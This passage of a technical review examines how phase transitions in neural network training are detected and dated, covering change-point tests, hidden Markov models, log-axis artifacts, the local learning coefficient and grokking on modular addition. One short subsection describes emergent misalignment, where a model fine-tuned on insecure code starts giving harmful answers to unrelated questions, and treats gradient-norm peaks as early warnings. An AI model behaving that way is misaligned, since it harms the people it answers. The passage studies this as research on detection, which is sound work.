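where the bars mark averages. The test takes the $k$ with the largest $G$ and checks whether noise alone would often produce a value that large. Trying every $k$ gives noise many chances to look like a change, so the bar has to be higher than for a single $k$ chosen in advance.

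This version assumes constant levels and independent noise, and a training run usually has neither. On a straight line, the difference between the two averages is the same for every $k$, so $G$ is largest at $k = n/2$, and the test places a change in the middle of a steady drift. The noise is not independent because each checkpoint's weights develop from those of the one before, and a slowly wandering measure can look as if it has changed level. One remedy is to add a sloping line to the descriptions being compared. Another is to run the test on negative controls, which are training runs whose algorithm is known not to change, and see how often it reports a change.

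### Hidden Markov models

Hu and colleagues used many measures at once. They computed 14 summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their norm and the variance of each matrix's singular values, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the resulting series. In such a model, every checkpoint $t$ belongs to a hidden state $s_t$, and

$$P(s_t = k \mid s_{t-1} = j) = A_{jk}, \qquad z_t \mid s_t = k \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

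where $z_t$ is the list of statistics. Each state has its own typical values $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Fitting the model assigns a state to every checkpoint, and a transition is a change of state.

The method is good at comparing runs. When a small transformer was trained on addition modulo 113, all 40 seeds started in one state and reached low loss in another, but some went there directly and others passed through one or two states on the way. The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in when it converged. Hu and colleagues point out that this describes runs after the fact and does not forecast convergence. When they added layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector inside the network, and used smaller batches, the network converged about 30 times faster and every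 seed followed the same path.

The method is much weaker at detecting new algorithms. Because each state has fixed typical values, the model has to represent gradual change as a series of jumps between states. On CIFAR-100, where training was smooth and barely depended on the seed, it still divided every run into states, with the weight norms rising from each state to the next. It can also miss important changes. In the original modular addition runs, the network memorized its training data without leaving its starting state.

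Hu and colleagues rescale each statistic to have the same standard deviation over a run, so one that barely changed can count as much as one that grew tenfold.

The staircase problem may also affect larger models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new seeds for each of five small Pythia language models and fitted five-state models to the weights. For the 14-million-parameter model, the state changed on average at steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 of 143,000, so the last four states each lasted an average of 33,000 to 36,000 steps. Such even lengths would be expected if the fit had cut a slow drift into equal pieces, but they don't rule out real events at those steps.

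The states were more informative about instability. Two runs of the 410-million-parameter model had loss spikes, and both left the usual sequence of states long before their test scores got worse. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably from the states.

### Logarithmic steps and smooth curves

Many papers plot training on a logarithmic axis, on which step 100 is as far from step 1,000 as step 1,000 is from step 10,000. This keeps the early steps visible, but it can make a smooth curve look abrupt. Suppose that an effective rank decays from 100 toward 20 according to

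$$R(t) = 20 + 80\,e^{-t/10{,}000}$$

It falls fastest at the very first step and ever more slowly afterwards, so nothing that deserves the name of a transition takes place. A researcher who saves checkpoints at powers of ten gets this list:

| Step | Effective rank | Fall since the previous checkpoint | Fall per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | | |
| 10 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
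| 1,000 | 92.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 4.8 |
| 100,000 | 20.0 | 29.4 | 0.3 |

The last column shows that the rank's decline was slowing throughout, even though the rank seems to stay flat for three checkpoints and then collapse. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the same researcher would see falls of 7.6, 6.9 and 6.2, and would have no reason to suspect a jump.

Saving more checkpoints does not help if the axis stays logarithmic. The slope on such an axis is

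$$\frac{dR}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{dR}{dt}$$

so the axis multiplies the true rate of change by the step number. For this curve, the product is largest in size at exactly step 10,000. The steepest-slope rule would report a transition there, and that "transition" is only the time constant of the decay. The inflection, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to level off, also exists only on the logarithmic axis. This matters because Hu and colleagues define a phase transition in the loss as a period containing a lasting inflection, and the axis alone can create one.

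A logarithmic step axis compresses late changes the most. On a plot that starts at step 1, a gradual change from step 70,000 to step 130,000 occupies about a quarter of the distance between two powers of ten, so it looks abrupt. A change that takes only a hundred steps at the beginning of training can fill a third of the same plot.

### Checkpoint spacing limits the date

Van der Wal and colleagues report that the Pythia models have checkpoints at step 0, at every power of two up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. If a measure drifts at a constant rate, its change from one checkpoint to the next roughly doubles each time until step 2,000 and is constant after that. Plotted against checkpoint number, the drift seems to accelerate and then abruptly settle into a constant rate. Induction heads form in these models at around step 1,000, so it would be easy to attribute the bend in the plot to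 the new heads, even though the checkpoint schedule produced it.

An event can't be dated more precisely than the gap between the checkpoints on either side of it. If induction heads are absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, they formed at some point in those 488 steps, during which the model processed about a billion tokens. The timing of the attention sinks and very large activations that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in Pythia at around step 1,000 is similarly uncertain. If two measures both change between steps 1,000 and 2,000, we can't tell which changed first. If one changes in that gap and the other in the next, the delay between them could be anything from almost nothing to almost 2,000 steps. A developer who has kept both the optimizer's internal state and the order of the data can resume training from the checkpoint before the event and save checkpoints much more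 often. Without both, the rerun may diverge from the original run.

Averaging over seeds blurs the date in another way. Suppose that a measure jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step in every run, but at a different step in each. The average at step $t$ is then the share of runs that have already jumped. In the five-state models of van der Wal and colleagues, the second change of state for the 14-million-parameter size came at step 38,000, with a spread of about 3,500 steps. If the dates follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, the average takes about 7,000 steps to rise from 16% to 84%, even if each run jumps in a single step. For the first change in the 410-million-parameter model, the spread was 22,600 steps even without the two unstable runs, so the average would show hardly any jump. With three seeds, the average rises in three separate jumps, which makes a single transition look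 like a process in three stages.

Locating the transition in each run separately and reporting the spread avoids this. Shifting the runs so that their jumps line up before averaging restores a real jump, but it also creates one from noise. If every noisy curve is aligned at its own largest rise, the average will rise there too.

### Counting crossings in image classifiers

A study of ResNets, a family of image classifiers, shows how much can hang on the rule. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, fine-tuned 75 pretrained networks with 18, 50 or 101 layers. The measure was class separability, the share of the representations' total variance that lies between the averages of the classes:

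$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S_W) + \mathrm{Tr}(S_B)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)$ is the variance between class averages and $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)$ is the variance within classes. Jithendrakumar counted a phase transition whenever $S$ changed by more than 5% of its starting value between consecutive measurements in at least one of four parts of the network.

The measurements were five epochs apart in a run of 50 epochs, so a run could have at most about ten transitions. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the 101-layer networks averaged 8.7. An event that occurs in nearly every interval is hard to call abrupt. The count also depends heavily on the spacing. A steady drift of 1.2% per epoch passes the threshold at every measurement if they are five epochs apart, but never if they are one epoch apart.

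Networks with more transitions had lower test accuracy, with correlations of −0.84 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on CIFAR-100. Most of this correlation reflects differences between architectures. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer networks averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5% accuracy, while the 101-layer networks averaged 8.7 transitions and 74.0% accuracy, and depth alone predicted accuracy better than the number of transitions did. Among networks of the same architecture, the correlation was +0.04 on CIFAR-10 and −0.26 on CIFAR-100, and neither was statistically significant.

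Jithendrakumar relies more on a control that treats depth as a number. With this control, the correlation on CIFAR-100 is −0.69 and significant. But the 50-layer and 101-layer networks both averaged 7.8 transitions on that dataset, while the 18-layer networks averaged 0.8. A linear function of depth fits these averages poorly, so the control probably doesn't remove all of the difference between architectures. The raw correlations were weaker and not significant on a harder dataset and on corrupted images.

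The study did not test a range of thresholds, and its saved records lack the separability curves needed to do so. It also includes no intervention and no analysis of how any network classifies images. The deeper networks had more intervals of large change in class separability and ended up less accurate, but the data don't show that any of them changed its algorithm.

### Distance between output distributions

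Instead of tracking a chosen quantity, a researcher can measure how much a model's output changes between neighboring checkpoints. Arnold and colleagues do this by taking $L$ checkpoints on each side of a candidate date, averaging the probabilities of output texts on each side, and computing the distance between the two averages. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the averaged probabilities of a text $x$, the distance that they mostly use works out to

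$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{(p(x) - q(x))^2}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

$D$ is 0 when the two sides are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text. A peak in $D$ marks a candidate transition. A steady drift leaves $D$ roughly flat, an advantage over a level threshold, but only if the checkpoints are evenly spaced.

Arnold and colleagues applied this to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using ten tokens of output per prompt. With $L = 1$ and very short prompts such as "I" or "?", the average distance peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single odd checkpoint, where the output changed sharply before nearly returning to normal at the next one. The researchers confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side. Any rule based only on differences between neighboring checkpoints would have flagged a transition.

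Using $L = 6$ averages out such outliers. The largest remaining peaks were at the start of training and around step 80,000, when the distribution of the weights in one attention layer also changed quickly. However, the wider window can merge events less than about 6,000 steps apart into one peak.

The distance also measures changes only on the chosen prompts. If every prompt listed its numbers in ascending order, $D$ would stay at 0 even if the network from the first section switched from copying the last number to comparing all three. Arnold and colleagues found that the timing of some peaks changed with the prompt, which suggests that the model learned different behaviors at different times.

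Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical image classifiers on identical batches and slightly changed the weights of one network in each pair partway through. In one architecture, a change made before about step 2,500 led the two networks to disagree on many test images, while a later change had little effect. Because this date comes from an intervention, it is more reliable than one read from a bend in a curve. However, it marks the end of a period in which training is very sensitive to small disturbances, which may not be a change in algorithm, since the two networks might use the same algorithm and still disagree.

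### Emergent misalignment as a dated transition

In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Its onset can be dated by the change in the model's behavior or by the peak in the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient vector and measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the change in behavior came substantially later than the peak. The peak could therefore serve as an early warning.

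The same paper describes experiments in which Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models by training an added rank-one weight matrix. They found that the direction responsible for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps. The effective rank of the added matrix could not have revealed this change, because every rank-one matrix has an effective rank of 1.

It is less clear which of the two dates should count as the transition. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* treats the gradient peak as a precursor and predicts a delay before the behavior changes, but acknowledges that other accounts treat the peak as the transition itself. Both views could be right, one about the change in the weights and the other about the change in behavior. A direction can form in the weights while its effect is still too small to raise the number of answers that people judge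 harmful, which then rises only after more training. A peak in the gradient norm would not by itself show that the direction is harmful.

### The local learning coefficient

Networks usually have many directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss. The local learning coefficient measures how much of this freedom, called degeneracy, there is around a given set of weights $w^*$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks toward zero,

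$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that often equals 1. Suppose a network has two weights and the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight doesn't affect it, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A lower coefficient means more degeneracy and, in this sense, a simpler solution. The local learning coefficient is the same quantity as $\lambda_\alpha$ in the free-energy formula of Chen and colleagues.

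The coefficient doesn't depend on the size of any nonzero curvature, so a loss of $100w_1^2$ has the same coefficient as $w_1^2$. It does depend on more than the number of free directions. A direction in which the loss grows as $w^4$ contributes 1/4, halfway between the 1/2 from an ordinary quadratic direction and the 0 from a free one.

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the coefficient by letting the weights wander around a checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises:

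$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss constrains the weights as they move, and the expectation is over the weights visited. A spring-like term keeps the weights close to the checkpoint. If it is too weak, they move to a better solution and the estimate fails. The definition requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint in the middle of training generally is not, but the estimates were still stable when the spring-like term was strong enough. Computing them for all the checkpoints of a language model with only about 3 million parameters took about 200 hours on one GPU.

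Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve of estimates and place boundaries where it is nearly flat, so their method locates the pauses between changes. They measure the slope against the logarithm of the training step. This doesn't move the points where the curve is exactly flat, but it affects which points count as nearly flat, because the same drift per step gives a slope a hundred times as large at step 100,000 as at step 1,000.

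The method divided the two-layer language model's training into five stages. Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it learned common phrases of three and four tokens and began to use position. Heads that attend to the previous token developed from step 6,500, and induction heads appeared between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The last stage had no notable change. Other seeds gave similar divisions.

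This is better evidence than a jump alone, because the researchers looked inside the model at each stage. However, they already had the boundaries and were looking for changes to match them. The development was also partly continuous across those boundaries. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to work together in the second stage, before there was any measurable effect on outputs or attention. Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal link between degeneracy and structure has not yet been shown.

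Their second network, trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input, shows that rank and attention entropy can change after most of a skill has been learned. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, the network learned to use the examples. Near the end of that stage, when it already had most of the skill, its embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions) began to lose singular values, and several heads settled into concentrated attention patterns that did not depend on the input. In the following two stages, the coefficient fell markedly, indicating a simpler solution, and many normalization weights went to zero, but the network became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

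### Heads that divide up the numbers

A list-sorting network allows a closer comparison between the local learning coefficient and rank. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each position of the sorted list, the network attends to the smallest number larger than the current one and copies it. They tracked the coefficient along with circuit rank, the sum of the ordinary ranks of four matrices. Each head has one matrix that describes where it attends and another that describes what it copies. Each matrix starts at rank 48.

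The network learned to sort within the first few hundred steps, while the coefficient rose. At first both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. As they specialized in separate ranges, the coefficient and the circuit rank fell and the loss improved further. The matrices show a real reorganization, but it is less obviously a new algorithm, since the network still sorts by finding and copying the next larger number, and only the ranges each head handles have changed.

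Both measures can fall without the heads specializing. In a network with one head, which can't divide up the work, the circuit rank fell and the coefficient fell slightly. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed layer normalization and kept weight decay, the circuit rank fell a long way while the network was still sorting with only 20% accuracy, which they attribute to weight decay. The coefficient began to fall only later, when the heads specialized, so it tracked specialization better in this case.

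Later in training, at around step 5,900, the third head of a three-head network stopped helping to copy numbers and began to suppress them, a function that other researchers have also found in GPT-2. The loss on lists of closely spaced numbers fell, but neither the coefficient nor the circuit rank reflected the change.

The dates deserve some caution because Urdshals and Urdshals set the boundaries between stages partly by looking at the matrices and partly from changes in the measures, which builds in some agreement between the two. They would not have identified the stage with overlapping heads if they had used Hoogland and colleagues' rule without looking at the matrices.

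## Modular addition: does the entropy of representations fall before generalization?

Addition modulo 97 uses the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps around after 96, so 60 + 50 gives 110 − 97 = 13. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums, so researchers can train a small network on 20% or 30% of them, each written as "a b =", and test it on the rest. Small transformers often grok on this task, and the algorithm they learn has been worked out in detail. Researchers can therefore check how much of that algorithm was in place when the entropy of the representations changed.

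### The Fourier algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The transformer represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds a second number by rotating further. A full turn leads back to the start, just as addition modulo 113 wraps around to 0 after 112.

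The embedding converts each number $a$ into the cosine and sine of an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence 0 to 112 goes round the circle, and this network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these values together, which gives the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

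$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

The output matrices compare the result with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a + \theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum over the five frequencies.

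One frequency alone would barely separate the answers, because some wrong answer always lies one position away from the right one on the circle and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the answer that is one too high scores about −2. That wrong answer is fairly close to the right one on the circle with frequency 14 but almost opposite it on the circle with frequency 52.

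Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by intervention. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The output depends on ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

Not every network multiplies in this way. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the Pizza algorithm, in which the MLP instead doubles the angle of the averaged point. Zhong and colleagues note that this takes only absolute values, which are easier for a ReLU network to compute than products. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which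 recovers a number from its remainders. The difference between the two algorithms matters little for spectral entropy, since both end with cosines and sines of the sum at a few frequencies.

### The algorithm forms gradually

Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the finished algorithm each earlier checkpoint contained, using two losses. Restricted loss is computed with only the five final frequencies kept in the logits, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed. It is low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

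These measures divide training into three phases. During memorization, up to step 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together. During circuit formation, from step 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. During cleanup, up to about step 14,000, weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution, and test loss drops. This drop is abrupt, but the algorithm took about 8,000 steps to form, most of them before the network could generalize.

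Researchers could not have used restricted loss to monitor this run during training, because the five frequencies were known only at the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Entropy can be measured during training because it does not depend on knowing the final mechanism.

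Parts of the algorithm may exist even during memorization. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two-layer networks without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, which grow at different speeds. The frequency that comes to dominate is usually one that starts out large and whose input and output waves are already nearly aligned. The network memorizes its training data while each neuron still contains several frequencies, and weight decay later prunes the weaker ones. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks that could not generalize because many of their training labels were wrong. These networks had a test accuracy of 0.40%, but idealized networks built from the positions of their neurons' waves reached 95.8%.

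If transformers develop in a similar way, the pruning of weaker frequencies should gradually lower the entropy of their representations, starting well before test accuracy is high.

### A threshold near 0.61

Truong and colleagues looked for such a decline in one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the sums modulo 97, with ten seeds. Every 200 steps, they computed the normalized spectral entropy of the representations on a fixed set of 512 training examples. Test accuracy reached 99%, their definition of grokking onset, at step 14,360 on average. By then, entropy had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609. The layer is 128 wide, so the effective rank of its representations is $128^{\tilde H}$, where $\tilde H$ is the normalized entropy. This rank fell from about 44 to 19.

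They treat 0.609 as a critical threshold and report that entropy fell below it before the onset in all ten runs, with a mean lead of 1,020 steps. The threshold cannot work quite like that, because 0.609 is the average entropy at the onset itself. Unless all the runs have the same value, some must be above average, and if entropy only ever declines, as Truong and colleagues describe, those runs had not yet reached 0.609 when they generalized. The values they list for a second set of five runs show this directly:

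| Seed | Grokking onset (step) | Entropy at onset | At or below 0.609? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,300 | 0.607 | yes |
| 1 | 11,300 | 0.617 | no |
| 2 | 12,000 | 0.555 | yes |
| 3 | 9,200 | 0.654 | no |
| 4 | 26,500 | 0.621 | no |

Three of the five were still above the threshold at the onset. In the original ten runs, the values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one of those runs was above it too.

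The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, in which Truong and colleagues date the "collapse" to the first time that entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 over five measurements, or 1,000 steps. But an appendix gives the same 1,020 steps as the time between entropy crossing 0.609 and the onset. This drop does suggest that entropy fell unusually fast shortly before the onset, since 0.05 is roughly four times its average decline up to that point, which was about 0.012 per 1,000 steps.

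### Before generalization, or during it

Whether a lead of 1,020 steps counts as "before generalization" depends on how long test accuracy takes to rise. In similar transformers trained on 30% of the sums, Mehendale and Chopra found that test accuracy had already reached about 60% roughly 900 steps before it crossed their onset threshold of 95%. Restricted loss was halfway down about 2,000 steps before the onset, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before it. If the runs of Truong and colleagues were similar, the fast drop in entropy came when the network was already partly generalizing and losing its memorized solution. Measuring the lead from the first clear rise in test accuracy, say to 10%, would settle whether the drop comes before generalization.

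Other measures of representations tend to drop as test accuracy rises. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers on modular division and tracked intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways nearby points vary. They estimated it from each point's two nearest neighbors. In $d$ dimensions, the second neighbor is typically $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as the first, so it is twice as far on a line but only 7% farther in ten dimensions. The intrinsic dimension dropped suddenly when the networks grokked. In some runs that grokked late, it rose before it dropped.

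*Deep Grokking* (2024) reports similar timing in 12-layer MLPs, where the rank of the features fell as test accuracy rose. But the effective rank of the weights falls fastest after the onset. The next section covers this difference.

### A decline without a jump

The entropy of the representations falls for most of training. In the ten original runs, 86% of all measurements lie between memorization and the onset, and entropy declined throughout that period. Truong and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of steps $\Delta T$ remaining until the onset:

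$$\Delta T \approx 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}$$

According to this curve, entropy is 0.144 above the threshold 10,000 steps before the onset and 0.036 above it 1,000 steps before. A quarter of the fall therefore occurs in the last tenth of that period, so the decline accelerates, but not abruptly. After the onset, entropy kept falling at a mean rate of 0.036 per 1,000 steps, the same as in the 1,000 steps before it. The fitted curve has no break at 0.609, even though test accuracy jumps. Averaging over runs can smooth out sharper drops in individual runs, which the 0.05 rule seems to detect.

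The threshold of 0.609 doesn't follow from modular addition itself, either. A network that represents the sum with five equally strong frequencies needs ten directions, so its normalized entropy in a layer of 128 dimensions is $\ln 10/\ln 128 \approx 0.47$. If it instead uses all 48 frequencies available modulo 97 at equal strength, it needs 96 directions, and the entropy is 0.94. Both networks could add perfectly. He et al. found that wide two-layer networks trained modulo 23 did use every available frequency. The entropy at which a network generalizes thus depends on how many frequencies it uses and how strong they are, so the threshold probably won't carry over to another architecture.

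Truong and colleagues found different thresholds for other tasks. The threshold was 0.655 for composing permutations of five objects, and the 0.05 rule detected a collapse before the onset in only five of ten runs. They report a threshold of 0.589 and a mean onset at step 21,560 for both subtraction and multiplication modulo 97. An exact match between separate experiments is surprising, so these figures need checking.

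To connect entropy with the algorithm, they also measured Fourier alignment in the second set of runs. For each of the ten directions in which the representations vary most, they found the cosine or sine wave of $a+b$ that best correlated with it, then averaged the ten correlations. This score rose from 0.115 at the start to about 0.62 at the onset. Before the onset, its correlation with entropy averaged −0.82.

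That is what one would expect if falling entropy reflects the formation of Fourier features, but it is weak evidence, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions during training have a strong negative correlation. Their combined p-value, below $10^{-168}$, treats successive measurements of one network as if they were independent. Correlating the changes between measurements would be more informative, as would measuring runs that never generalize. Mehendale and Chopra measured such runs for a related score, how close the weights are to a single wave. The score rose before the onset in nearly all the transformers that grokked, but also in all seven that didn't.

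### Forecasting the onset

Truong and colleagues use the fitted curve to forecast the onset during training and report an average error of 3% to 4%. They measured this error one step before the onset, when a forecast of "the next step" would have been almost exactly right. An error of 3.2% is about 460 steps in a run of average length. They also report a more useful figure, a 95% prediction interval of about 6,000 steps either way for a single run.

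They also report a mean advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first moment when the forecast is within 20% of the true onset. Nobody could identify that moment during training, because the true onset is still unknown. An early forecast may also be accurate without any measurement of the run. For three of the five runs in the table above, the median onset of the other four, which is available before training starts, is within 8% of the true onset. For the fastest and slowest runs, it is wrong by 32% and 56%, and a measurement made during training would be most useful in those cases.

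Entropy probably adds information about a network's progress beyond what elapsed steps provide. The fastest and slowest runs took 9,200 and 26,500 steps, but their entropies at the onset were only 0.033 apart. Truong and colleagues report that the distance from the threshold explained about half of the variation in the remaining time, much more than the size of the weights did. They did not include elapsed steps in this comparison, but for the five onsets in the table, a linear fit to elapsed steps would explain only about an eighth of the variation.

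It is less suitable as a signal to stop training. If the threshold comes 1,020 steps before the onset, as Truong and colleagues report, test accuracy is still below 99% at that point. This conflicts with their suggestion that stopping at the threshold would save the last 7% of steps without any loss of accuracy.

### Mixing representations

To find out whether the fall in entropy contributes to generalization, Truong and colleagues tried to prevent it. At every training step they mixed each example's representation $z_i$ with that of the next example in the batch:

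$$\tilde z_i = 0.9\,z_i + 0.1\,z_{i+1}$$

They then trained the network on the average of two losses, one for the original representations and one for the mixed ones. All ten networks still grokked, but the mean onset moved from step 14,360 to 19,420, which they report as a delay of 5,020 steps (p = 0.044). The p-value comes from a one-sided test for a delay, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

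In a larger experiment, Truong and colleagues also rescaled the weights throughout training to match their size in the baseline runs. Of 30 networks, 28 grokked within 50,000 steps, with a mean delay of 8,304 steps (p = 0.00005). The mean leaves out the other two networks, so it understates the effect. This is good evidence that mixing delays grokking, and that the delay is not due to a change in the overall size of the weights. However, the delay was longer than with mixing alone, so rescaling may also have slowed training. They report no runs with rescaling alone.

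It is much less clear that entropy is the reason. Mixing has almost no direct effect on spectral entropy. If neighboring examples in a batch are unrelated, the covariance of the mixed representations is

$$(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)\,\Sigma = 0.82\,\Sigma$$

where $\Sigma$ is the original covariance. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same 18%, so their shares and the entropy stay the same. Mixing can keep entropy high only by changing what the network learns, and it does change the training objective: the network must give the right answer even when a tenth of the representation belongs to another example. That could slow the formation of the algorithm directly, and entropy would then stay high because the algorithm was late.

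Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out possible side effects such as altered gradients, changes in the optimizer's running averages and effects on attention, so they call their evidence "interventional" instead of causal. Adding random noise of the same size to the representations would be a helpful comparison. If the noise delayed grokking as much while entropy fell as usual, entropy would not explain the delay.

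Truong and colleagues state that mixing keeps entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten networks trained with mixing alone generalized. If both statements are true, entropy does not have to fall below the threshold for a network to generalize.

### Low entropy without generalization

Truong and colleagues also trained an MLP, a network without attention, on addition modulo 41. It memorized its training data within 500 steps. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps and its Fourier alignment never exceeded 0.052. A transformer trained on the same task grokked at step 1,600. A fall in entropy is therefore not enough for generalization, and using the threshold to predict generalization would have given a false positive for the MLP.

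Truong and colleagues suggest that attention favors Fourier features and that their MLP lacked this advantage, but the MLP may only have needed other settings or more time. Other MLPs have learned this task. The two-layer MLPs in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) grokked consistently given enough data and training, and the paper gives an exact formula for weights that solve the task. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained MLPs with four hidden layers on 20% of the sums modulo 97, and all five seeds grokked. The average delay after memorization was 45,600 steps, compared with 50,800 for their transformers. With narrower layers, a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay, none of five otherwise similar MLPs grokked. One of their two-layer MLPs took 212,000 steps.

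Truong and colleagues conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary for generalization in their setting. In support, they report that the two norm-matched runs that failed to generalize never crossed the entropy threshold. They validated this threshold only for one-layer transformers on small algebraic tasks and do not claim that it holds for other architectures, or that entropy is the only signature of grokking. They also point out that ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

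Transformers that memorize without generalizing are a closer negative control than an MLP. *Less is More* (2025) trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 197 with between 10% and 50% of the sums, using five seeds for each amount. Only those trained on more than 20% of the sums generalized within 60,000 steps. In these, the intrinsic dimension of the representations dropped as validation accuracy began to rise, while in the others it stayed mostly flat. The two groups had different amounts of training data, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing seeds that grok with seeds that don't, using the same data and settings, would avoid this problem.

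## Modular addition: does the rank of the weights fall before or after generalization?

Networks that grok often end up with weights of low effective rank. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this rank falls as the network generalizes, and suggests that weight decay may drive grokking by pushing the network toward low rank after it has memorized its training data. If so, the rank should start to fall before test accuracy rises, and lowering it artificially should make the network generalize sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested both predictions, mainly on addition modulo 97.

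### The timing in transformers

They trained one-layer transformers from 30 seeds, saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and tracked the effective rank of the MLP input weights, the matrix the MLP block applies to its input. Twenty-nine of the runs grokked. These runs all memorized their training data within 250 steps, but their grokking onset (95% test accuracy) ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The fall in rank should therefore come at about the same step in every run if it is a delayed effect of memorization, and move with the onset if it is part of generalization.

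The effective rank fell twice. Weight decay alone caused the first fall. It multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, so only 2% of the random initial values remained by step 4,000, while the gradient maintained the part of the weights that training had built. The random values were spread over all directions, so as they faded, the effective rank dropped to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later grokked. A researcher who measured from step 0 would find that 68% of the total decrease came before the onset, and might conclude that compression precedes generalization.

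Mehendale and Chopra therefore counted only changes after step 4,000. The second fall was steepest 905 steps after the onset on average, with a standard deviation of 506 steps, and the times of the two events were strongly correlated across runs (r = 0.99). They chose this measure using the first 15 seeds, where the lag was 964 steps. In 15 further seeds the lag was 850 steps, so the result does not depend on fitting the measure to the data.

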